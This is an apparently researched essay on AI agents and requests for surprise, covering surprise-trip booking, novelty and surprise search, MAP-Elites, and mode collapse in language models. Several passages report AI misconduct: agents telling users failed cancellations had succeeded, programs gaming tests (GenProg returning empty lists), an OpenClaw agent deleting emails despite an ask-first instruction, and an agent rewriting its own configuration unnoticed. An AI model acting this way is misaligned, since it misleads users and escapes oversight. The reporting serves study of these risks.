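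Travel is among the tasks people are most willing to hand over to an AI. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, it had the highest average rating of nine areas of life, at 2.40 on a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (the AI does all of it). Mental health had the lowest, at 1.51. Even for travel, only 21.1% of responses favoured leaving the entire task to AI.

One respondent, writing about appointments, wanted the AI to find a time but "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep this kind of control, so the wish to make the final decision may be less common than the researchers' summary suggests. Other respondents may have taken that control for granted. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling also wanted less of it. Some travellers, for example, enjoy comparing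 hotels as part of the holiday.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks that included planning a three-day holiday with flights, accommodation and activities. Participants were generally impressed and mostly succeeded, but the tasks were deliberately simple. The researchers also found that the agents expected trust before they had earned it and overwhelmed people with messages. An agent planning a surprise trip needs even more trust, because the user must let it spend money on something they can't inspect. Sending fewer messages would also help it keep the surprise.

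### The weekend

Before booking anything, the traveller's agent should propose a scope, much as the assistant did for the London trip. It might suggest a limit of £500, including bags and transfers, with a departure after six on Friday and a return by Sunday night. It should ask an open question about places and activities to rule out, since she may have just come back from Lisbon or be unable to manage many stairs. The agent should also say that it will write only to the companies it books with, so if a Friday departure would mean leaving work early, she can arrange that herself.

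The budget has to cover the whole trip. A £60 flight to an airport two hours from the city may require a £90 taxi at midnight. She can't look up prices without knowing the destination, so the agent should keep some of the £500 unspent and tell her roughly what meals will cost.

The agent can make a refundable booking, so that it can act without making a final commitment. Refundable bookings usually cost more. Say the refundable version of a trip is £440 and the non-refundable one £400. If the traveller cancels with probability p, the refundable trip costs her 440 × (1 − p) on average, while the other always costs £400. The refundable one is cheaper on average if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. People who don't know where they are going may be more likely to change their minds, so the extra £40 is probably worth paying here, though it may not be if she tells the agent that she has never cancelled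 a trip.

A refundable booking protects the traveller only if the agent can cancel it. Liu also tested cancellations that the platform obstructed, for example with special offers to stay. In 184 of 440 cases where the cancellation failed, the agent told the user that it had succeeded. The traveller should therefore get a cancellation number or other proof. One respondent in the delegation survey wanted the same from an agent cancelling a subscription.

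She and the agent also need to agree on what happens if she doesn't reply before the cancellation deadline. If the agent keeps the booking, she may pay for a trip she has forgotten about, but if it cancels when her phone was just off, she may lose a weekend she was looking forward to. Cancelling is the safer default for her money, and a reminder two days before the deadline makes her less likely to lose the trip by accident.

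Before the deadline, the agent should tell her the total cost, the times, the cancellation terms and what to pack. It should give the price in pounds, since złoty would reveal the country. It should also tell her whether she needs a passport or a visa, even if this narrows down the destination. The agent can do all this without lying. If she asks whether it is Gdańsk, the agent can offer to tell her or decline to answer, but it shouldn't falsely say no.

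The destination may be hard to keep secret, since the hotel will probably send a confirmation email and its name may show up on her bank statement. The agent shouldn't hide these from her without permission, because changing what she sees in her own inbox is another side effect. It can warn her about them or, if she agrees, move the emails to a folder. She should also be able to look up the full itinerary at any time, for example if she is ill or a relative needs to reach her.

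The traveller might name a friend who can see the plan. The friend could catch a mistaken ticket to Porto Alegre, or point out that the traveller's former husband lives in the chosen city, without spoiling the surprise. The agent shouldn't choose the friend for her, because sharing someone's travel plans can put them at risk.

### Blind booking

Airlines that sell blind bookings had to solve some of these problems without AI. The customer pays before knowing the destination but can exclude places she doesn't want, so she has some control over where she goes without choosing it.

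Excluding a few places makes a trip only slightly less surprising. If an airline offers ten equally likely cities, the one chosen has a surprisal of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the customer rules out four, this falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If an agent can choose from 200 cities, ruling out ten lowers the surprisal by only about 0.07 bits, so the traveller can exclude quite a few places and still have no idea where she is going.

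Customers given an airline's list also know that the worst they can get is their least favourite of the cities they left on it. A traveller who tells an agent "anywhere you like" has no such assurance. But an agent can accept exclusions that are hard to express by crossing out names, such as "nowhere I'd have to drive" or "nowhere that will be full of stag parties". It can also consider what the traveller has enjoyed before, while an airline has a commercial interest in filling empty seats.

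The agent could copy the airline and show her a list of 20 cities, all within her budget and available on her dates. She crosses out five, and the agent books one of the rest. If the remaining 15 are equally likely, the destination still has a surprisal of 3.9 bits. She gives up the chance of going somewhere she would never have thought of, but she has seen every place the agent may send her.

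## How can a search seek novelty within fixed limits?

If an agent fills its list of 20 cities with the most popular ones, the traveller will see only places she could have thought of herself. The agent needs a way to search for unusual places that still fit her budget and dates.

Researchers who study open-endedness, the ability of a system to keep producing new things, have worked on searching for novelty within limits for decades. Their experiments mostly involve simulated robots, so they offer only indirect evidence about how to interpret requests for surprise. But the researchers had to define exactly what counts as new and what is out of bounds before their programs could run.

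### Novelty search

Most search methods reward progress towards a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this often leads to dead ends. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in, which looks like the wrong direction.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards whatever differs most from earlier attempts. It is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidates, copies the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. Each round has four steps:

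1. Try out every candidate and describe what it did in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Find the candidate's k nearest neighbours, meaning the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from them, and add it to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
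4. Copy the highest scorers, with random changes, to make the next generation.

The score of a candidate x with nearest neighbours μ_1 to μ_k is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ_i dist(x, μ_i)

Only the nearest neighbours count towards novelty, because a dish that is almost the same as several earlier dinners isn't new, however much it differs from the rest. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored.

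A robot learning to walk on two legs shows why this can work. At first it falls over. A search that rewards distance will favour the robots that fall the furthest, which doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once the easy ways to fall have run out, a robot has to stay upright for a moment to do anything new. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those produced by a search that rewarded distance.

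They also tested the method on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One search rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, and novelty search rewarded them for stopping far from where others had stopped. A third search picked robots at random.

| Result | Novelty search | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
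| Medium maze, average robots tried | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing at random. But in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a still harder maze in only 24 of 50 runs, even with the best settings tested.

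The maze without outer walls is the most relevant to a request for surprise. Robots could wander off into empty space, where every spot was new but held no information about the maze. A chatbot that may suggest anything has the same problem, since it can always make a dinner new by adding another random ingredient. Limits may help a chatbot find good surprises as well as rule out bad ones.

The results also depended on how the program described behaviour. When it recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because the program treated robots in different places as the same if they were equally far from the goal. Recording the robot's position on a coarse grid worked much better. A four-by-four grid, the worst grid tested, took about three times as many attempts as exact coordinates but was still far better than rewarding closeness to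 the goal. Similarly, a chatbot that described dishes only by their calories would treat a fish stew and a trifle with equal calories as the same dish. If it compared the exact wording of recipes, it could mistake a reworded lasagne recipe for a new dish.

Lehman and Stanley's program could also stop as soon as a robot reached the goal, which is easy to check. A chatbot has no such test for whether the cook will be delighted.

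### Requirements first

Novelty search alone could easily choose satay for a cook with a peanut allergy. Minimal criteria novelty search, a 2010 variant, discards every candidate that fails a requirement and then looks for novelty among the rest. In two maze experiments, it found solutions more consistently than ordinary novelty search or a search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

Another option is to keep the forbidden candidates but subtract points from their scores, as with the penalty for side effects. However, a sufficiently novel dish can make up for any fixed penalty. That may be acceptable for mushrooms, which the cook merely dislikes, but avoiding the food she is allergic to should be a requirement.

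A strict requirement can hinder the search if the program applies it too early. If no candidate in the first generation meets it, the search has nothing to build on. A forbidden dish can also lead to a good one. For example, satay might give the chatbot the idea of skewers with a sunflower-seed sauce, which the cook has never tried and can eat. The chatbot can safely consider satay as long as it checks for peanuts before it suggests anything.

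An agent can't always do this, because trying something out may itself cause harm. For example, it can't message the traveller's boss just to see how he reacts. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposes a test for this harder kind of search, in which a program has to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.

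### Departing from a prediction

Novelty search compares a candidate with what came before, while surprise depends on what someone expected. *Surprise Search* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2016) therefore rewards candidates for being far from a prediction. The candidates are robots, and the program groups their final positions into clusters and measures how the centre of each cluster moved between the last two generations. It predicts that each centre will make the same move again, and rewards robots for stopping far from the nearest predicted point.

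If a chatbot's suggestions have become stranger every week, novelty search will favour an even stranger one, while surprise search may go back to a plain one.

In the hard maze, surprise search succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and novelty search in 48. Surprise search needed fewer attempts on average, 21,390 against 27,167, but the results varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favoured surprise search, because Gravina and colleagues chose its number of clusters by testing which worked best in each maze, but kept Lehman and Stanley's settings for novelty search.

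They also replaced the predictions with random points, and the search did badly, which suggests the predictions were useful. But the program made those predictions itself, whereas a chatbot would have to guess what the cook expects.

### The best of each kind

Novelty and surprise scores both ignore quality. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and a measure of performance, such as speed. The program divides each feature into ranges to make a grid, with a separate cell for each combination, such as tall, light robots or short, heavy ones.

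The search begins by placing random robots in their cells. Then it repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes a changed copy of the robot there and works out which cell the copy belongs in. The copy is kept if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot already there. Some cells may remain empty because no robot could have their combination of height and weight.

Candidates compete only with others of their kind, so an unusual one doesn't have to beat the overall favourite. Mouret and Clune credit Lehman and Stanley with observing that judging all kinds together is like racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers. If a chatbot ranks all dinners together by expected rating, for example, a good tripe stew will probably always rank below lasagne.

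Keeping many kinds of candidate can also help a search find the best one overall. Mouret and Clune tested small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks on average than a search that looked only for the best performer. Many of the good networks had ancestors in quite different parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary and planned to repeat the experiments.

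The user's choice of features limits what the program treats as different. If a chatbot sorts dinners by cuisine and cooking time, it won't keep a dish just because people eat it with their hands, though it might still suggest such a dish by chance.

### Five dinners

Suppose a chatbot is choosing between five dinners for the cook with the peanut allergy. For each dinner, it measures the distance to each of her earlier dinners and averages the two smallest distances. Recent suggestions have become steadily stranger, so it predicts that she expects something very odd. It also estimates how she would rate each dish out of ten, without taking her allergy into account. The numbers are made up.

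| Dinner | Two smallest distances | Novelty | Distance from prediction | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Plain omelette | 2 and 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Georgian chicken stew | 5 and 7 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Rice porridge with pickled plums | 7 and 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Satay | 8 and 10 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

If the chatbot looks only at ratings, it suggests lasagne. Novelty search picks the satay, which could kill her. If peanuts are ruled out, it picks the porridge instead. Surprise search with the same restriction picks the omelette, because after weeks of strange suggestions she no longer expects anything plain.

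To apply MAP-Elites, the chatbot sorts the four safe dishes by whether she knows the cuisine. Lasagne ranks above the omelette among the familiar dishes, and the stew ranks above the porridge among the unfamiliar ones. Since she asked for a surprise, the chatbot offers the stew, which she is likely to enjoy almost as much as the lasagne.

The winner also changes from one night to the next. If she eats the porridge, it joins the archive, and its novelty falls from 8 to 3.5, the average of 0 and 7. If the stew is at a distance of 4 from the porridge, its novelty also falls, from 6 to 4.5, but it now wins.

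### New and learnable

A search can run for a long time and still produce only minor variations. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, restate the definition in terms of prediction errors. Let L(t, s) be the average error an observer makes in predicting item s after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if

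for all t < s, there is some u > s with L(t, u) > L(t, s)

and learnable if

for all t < s < u, L(s, u) < L(t, u)

Suppose the cook has seen only the chatbot's first ten suggestions. If the suggestions are novel in this sense, some suggestion after the twentieth would be harder for her to predict than the twentieth. If they are learnable, she would predict the thirtieth better if she had seen twenty suggestions instead of ten.

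Television static isn't learnable, because earlier frames don't help anyone predict the next one. A chatbot that draws at random from a fixed list of 200 dishes isn't novel by this definition, because its later suggestions are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. Yet it might surprise the cook for months, so the definition is stricter than she needs. She also needs the dishes to be good, which the definition doesn't require.

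Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level. As it trains, its moves become new to an average player before they become new to an expert, but eventually they are too unusual for the average player to learn from. A system therefore remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. A professional chef might learn a lot from a dish that would only confuse a beginner.

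### Interest and approval

New and learnable things can still be dull. A robot could learn to stack three blocks, then three blocks slightly to the left, and so on. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to judge which tasks are interesting. Nobody has written down a formula for interestingness, but a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may have learned what people find interesting.

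*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to a system that writes its own tasks as computer code. After writing a task, the system finds the most similar ones in its archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interestingly different. This resembles the nearest-neighbour step in novelty search, but uses the model's judgement instead of an average distance. Such a model could recognise that changing the number of basil leaves in a lasagne from 30 to 31 doesn't make it a new dinner.

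However, people can find something interesting without approving of it. If the traveller's agent booked her into a monastery where bells rang at four every morning, she might tell the story for years and still wish she had slept. A cook can also enjoy a soup that she doesn't find interesting. And a model's prediction of what interests people in general is a poor guide to what will interest one person, who may have eaten Georgian food every week as a child.

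Interest is more useful for choosing among options that already meet the user's limits. It is a reason for the assistant to prefer the stew to a slightly different lasagne, but it is not evidence that the cook will like the stew.

Asking the user would be more reliable, but the cook doesn't know in advance what she will like, and looking at the candidates would spoil the surprise. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), six people guided a search through Lehman and Stanley's mazes with the help of novelty search. Ecoffet and colleagues report that early experiments of this kind made the search more efficient. Unlike the cook, though, those people could see the route to their goal.

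### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what a designer wants, the ideal objective, from what the program rewards, its explicit incentives. In an ordinary search the two are close. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is often only a guess at what will lead to something good. A chatbot relies on such a guess if it scores dinner ideas by how much they differ from past dinners, in the hope of delighting the cook.

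Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products. This makes the results hard to control, though examples from nature are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. One likely reason is that the breeders could inspect each generation before choosing the next, whereas nobody could recapture the toads. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations because they think there is too little evidence.

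Even a clearly stated goal can lead to unwanted results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose programs surprised them. In one of them, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to get further. He solved the problem by giving the creatures time to fall before he began measuring.

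In another case, researchers used the program GenProg to repair faulty software for sorting numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the software so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. Similarly, suggesting a glass of water as a main course would meet the requirement that dinner contain no peanuts and would probably be new to the cook, but it wouldn't provide a meal.

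As with side effects, nobody can list every requirement in advance. One group evolved a design for a lens system that beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The design met every formal requirement because nobody had thought to set a maximum thickness. People write rules for the cases they can imagine, so an assistant looking for surprises is especially likely to find such gaps.

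These programs were optimizing for stated goals rather than novelty, so the stories are evidence about badly specified goals and requirements. Lehman and colleagues also chose 32 of the best anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. In many cases, the researchers could fix the problem once they saw it.

### Keeping the limits fixed

Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers should address the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it widely. By definition, an open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, so passing safety tests now may be only weak evidence that its later outputs will be safe.

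But outputs can become harder to predict without becoming more harmful. A chatbot could suggest increasingly strange dinners that never include peanuts. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that a system will depart from human values. Much depends on whether someone can check each output before it has any effect. A list of ingredients is easy to check, but Sheth and colleagues worry about systems that make scientific discoveries, where it may be much harder to tell whether a finding could help someone make a biological weapon.

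A limit also has to stay in force while the system runs. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails, although the user had told it to ask before acting. The software had lost that instruction when it shortened the agent's working memory to make room. The user couldn't stop the agent remotely. In another incident, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

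Neither agent was searching for novelty, so the same thing could happen to an agent with an ordinary task. The traveller's budget would be safer somewhere the agent can't lose or rewrite it. A prepaid card with £500 on it would prevent the agent from spending more than that, whatever happens to its memory of the conversation.

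## Why are language models predictable when asked for surprise, and how far do prompts help?

A chatbot looking for an unusual dinner chooses among candidates that a language model generates. When people put the same open question to a model many times, or to many models, they often get the same few answers. Researchers call this concentration on typical answers mode collapse. Most of the research used ordinary requests, such as "write a metaphor about time", so it is mainly indirect evidence about requests for surprise.

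### How alike the answers are

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models came from more than twenty labs and included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations. Oaks were 95% of the trees they named, and hammers were 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

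The one-word limit doesn't explain this, because models answered "oak" just as often when Parikh removed the limit. The models also don't simply choose common words. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. People also favor certain examples, but the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data.

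Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions based on real conversations. It used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

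These scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a style, so they look alike next to answers to unrelated questions. A fairer comparison is with pairs that answer the same question but express different ideas. Those pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The rate in that test is still two to three times as high, but the difference is far less dramatic than in a comparison with answers to unrelated questions.

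Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study has human answers, so nobody knows whether people would mention a river less often than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some human answers online, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

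*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) has the largest collection, with 1.1 million poems generated by 16 open-weight models. The poems cover 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and the prompts varied in wording. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Models from the Ministral family opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of words made up 46 to 62% of word appearances, depending on the model, counting each word once per poem. The figure was 25% in a collection of published human poems, but that collection has only 1,442 poems, which may account for part of the gap.

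Yet the rarer words and rhymes were varied. Even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. The models also had different habits. The word "plea" appeared in up to 53% of the poems by one Gemma model, but in no more than 2% of those by any model outside its family. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable. This gives some hope that changing the prompt can produce surprises, since the models can already use unusual words and rhymes.

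### New to one user, common to everyone

An answer that thousands of people receive can still surprise each of them. If a user asks a chatbot to pick a word and thinks it is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 words, "serendipity" has a surprisal of about 10 bits for her. For someone who has read the census and expects "serendipity" 46% of the time, the surprisal is only 1.1 bits.

A user who asks twice may notice the repetition. If a chatbot without memory picks "serendipity" 46% of the time, she has a 21% chance of getting it both times. In the census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. These answers are unusual among language models, so they might surprise someone who has just switched from another chatbot, but only the first time she asks.

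Sameness also matters more when other people see the result. A designer naming a new product needs a name that chatbots haven't also suggested to her competitors. The site owner may be delighted with a hidden game that his visitors have already found on five other sites. If every travel agent's software sends its adventurous customers to the same quiet village, the destination will surprise each of them, but it will be crowded.

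### Why raters make typical answers more likely

One explanation is the human ratings that developers use in post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar, easy-to-read text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from an existing set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to judge an answer more helpful if a base model (one without post-training) gave it a higher probability.

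Zhang and colleagues describe the reward for an answer y, leaving out random noise, as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p_base(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, p_base is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Training looks for answers with a high reward, but it also applies a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a weight β. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

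p_base(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its probability under the base model raised to the power γ, and γ is greater than one whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose a base model suggests pasta with a probability of 0.6, risotto with 0.3 and a Georgian stew with 0.1, and raters think all three are equally good. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The stew's chance of being suggested falls from one in ten to one in 46.

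A surprising answer can still become more likely than a typical one if it is sufficiently better. In this example, the stew's true value must exceed pasta's by 3.6β, compared with 1.8β without typicality bias. Raters who know that the user asked for a surprise may well give the stew such an advantage, but raters judging ordinary dinner requests won't.

Squaring probabilities has the same effect as setting the temperature to 0.5. A temperature of 2 would reverse this if the software applied it to the probabilities of whole dinners, but the software applies it to each token, which risks making the sentence incoherent.

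### Sameness before the ratings

Raters can't be the whole explanation, because much of the variety disappears before the model is trained on their preferences. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from one model family, Tulu 3, at several stages. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences. In the census, too, supervised fine-tuning moved a model's answers towards those of other models more than any other single step did. The people who choose the examples may also have a typicality bias, but the experiment on ratings didn't test that.

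Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness further back, to the base model. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed it how to write metaphors. None of those 30 was about time, but the model still had a clear favourite metaphor for it. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not learn the comparison, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It did learn the sandwich comparison from five to seven copies of the example. An added example had much more influence when it used a comparison the model already favoured.

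This fits the formula for typicality bias quite well. Raising probabilities to a power can only widen an existing lead, so the bias would have nothing to magnify if the river had no lead in the base model.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute some researchers' conclusion that language models are bound to be repetitive. They measure the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, then compare a model's figure with that of the people it should resemble. For the three dinners, this chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, before the squaring and about 65% after it.

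Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on people's answers to large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four repeated 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers in the survey data. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar the solutions were, some models started out more varied than human programmers. With enough human examples, the models' variety came close to people's in both cases. The researchers also prove that a model that predicts the human answers nearly as well as possible can't be far off in variety.

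The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A large and varied set of examples can change a model's habits, though one odd example has little effect. But matching people's variety isn't enough when someone asks for a surprise, because a model that copied human cooks perfectly would still suggest common dishes like lasagne as often as they do.

### Turning up the temperature

Raising the temperature is the oldest remedy and the easiest for a developer to apply. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on OLMo-7B, an early and now-dated open model. They counted how many short word sequences in each text did not appear in the model's training data, and had another model grade the quality. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, the wording became steadily more original, but a combined score for originality and quality rose and then fell because the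 text got worse. The best temperature differed for stories, lines of poetry and practical problems, so no single setting would suit every request.

Developers can also change which tokens a model can sample. Min-p sampling discards any token that is much less likely than the most likely one, which should make high temperatures safer. Jiang and colleagues used it at a temperature of 2 in the test where 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies. They add that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity.

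For *Interrupting the Loop*, a study of base models, Ono Filho (2026) built a sampler that favours tokens far from the recent text but excludes very improbable ones. It roughly doubled the share of short phrases that didn't appear in the training data, but he could detect no difference in the ideas compared with ordinary sampling. A cook who asks for a surprising recipe might therefore get a familiar lasagne in unusual wording, when she probably wanted a new dish.

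### Asking for something unusual

Users usually can't change the sampler, but they can reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their 15 models on five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" and of the same request for eleven other topics. One told the model to act as a poet known for startling images. Another asked it to consider what most language models would write and then write something different, which is the closest prompt to "surprise me" in any of these experiments.

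All five rewordings made the answers more varied, as measured by similarity of meaning. The share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The model that sorted the answers by idea couldn't place 39 to 45% of those from reworded prompts, compared with 20% of those from the original prompts. Some of the unplaced answers from reworded prompts may have been too original for its categories and others muddled, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so we can't tell which were which.

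In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared 25 prompts on 81 design tasks, such as improving an irrigation system. Some prompts followed elaborate methods that companies use to generate ideas. Others were short and asked for answers that were "wild, futuristic, or playful". The short prompts did at least as well on novelty as most of the elaborate ones. Carichon and colleagues suspect that words such as "wild" and "unconventional" explain this result, but they didn't test the words separately.

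The study measured novelty as distance from the ideas that two plain prompts had produced, so the plain prompts were bound to score low. No person rated the ideas. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are several generations old. Even with the better prompts, different models produced similar solutions, many of them digital.

In another part of the experiment, Carichon and colleagues added unexpected adjectives to the tasks themselves. Novelty rose but diversity fell, because the ideas moved away from the usual ones and closer to one another. The word "surprising" could have the same effect on a chatbot, leading it to suggest smoked miso to every cook who uses the word.

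How much a prompt can achieve depends on the model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026). Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality and differences between models for 41%. Another 12% came from particular combinations of the two, and 11% from running the same prompt again. So someone tired of a chatbot's ideas might gain about as much from trying another chatbot as from rewording the request. These shares would change with other prompts, and they come from a single task, scored by software with some bias towards longer ideas.

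### Ruling out earlier answers

A chatbot can also keep a list of what it has suggested and avoid everything on it, like the archive in novelty search. In a method called denial prompting, a second model picks out the main concepts in each answer, and the next prompt forbids them. Padmakumar and colleagues ran three rounds of this on OLMo-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of their old model. They also tried simply asking for novelty. Each cell gives the quality and then the originality of the wording, both from 0 to 1.

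| Task | Plain request | Asked for novelty | Earlier concepts barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.85 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.62 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.90 |
| Practical problems | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.78 |

Both methods lowered quality on all three tasks. They increased originality somewhat in the stories and poems, but not in the practical problems. Newer models may well lose less quality, but these figures can't show whether they do.

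Ruling out the obvious answer often produces the second most obvious one. If the chatbot rules out pasta after training has squared the probabilities, risotto and the stew are left with weights of 0.09 and 0.01. Risotto then comes up 90% of the time, compared with 75% in the base model. The census shows a similar pattern in real models, though nobody had told them to avoid anything. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were mustard.

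If the cook ruled out enough dishes, the chatbot would eventually suggest something other than risotto. But if many users' chatbots work through the same ranking, her tenth suggestion may be the same as everyone else's. She wouldn't notice the overlap, but a designer looking for an exclusive product name would.

The list has to name ideas, because a model that avoids only certain wording can still suggest lasagne in different words. But the ideas can't be so broad that they exclude most dishes. Barring "anything with tomato" after one bolognese, for example, would rule out the Georgian stew.

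### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. In their prompt, the user asks for five responses and can add that each should have a probability below 10%. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a range of jokes with probabilities gives a typical range, which is closer to the variety in the base model.

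One of the paper's examples used a prompt for a short story beginning with the words "Without a goodbye". Three stories from the direct request were all about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. Three from Verbalized Sampling had different subjects: an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

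| Task | Direct request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
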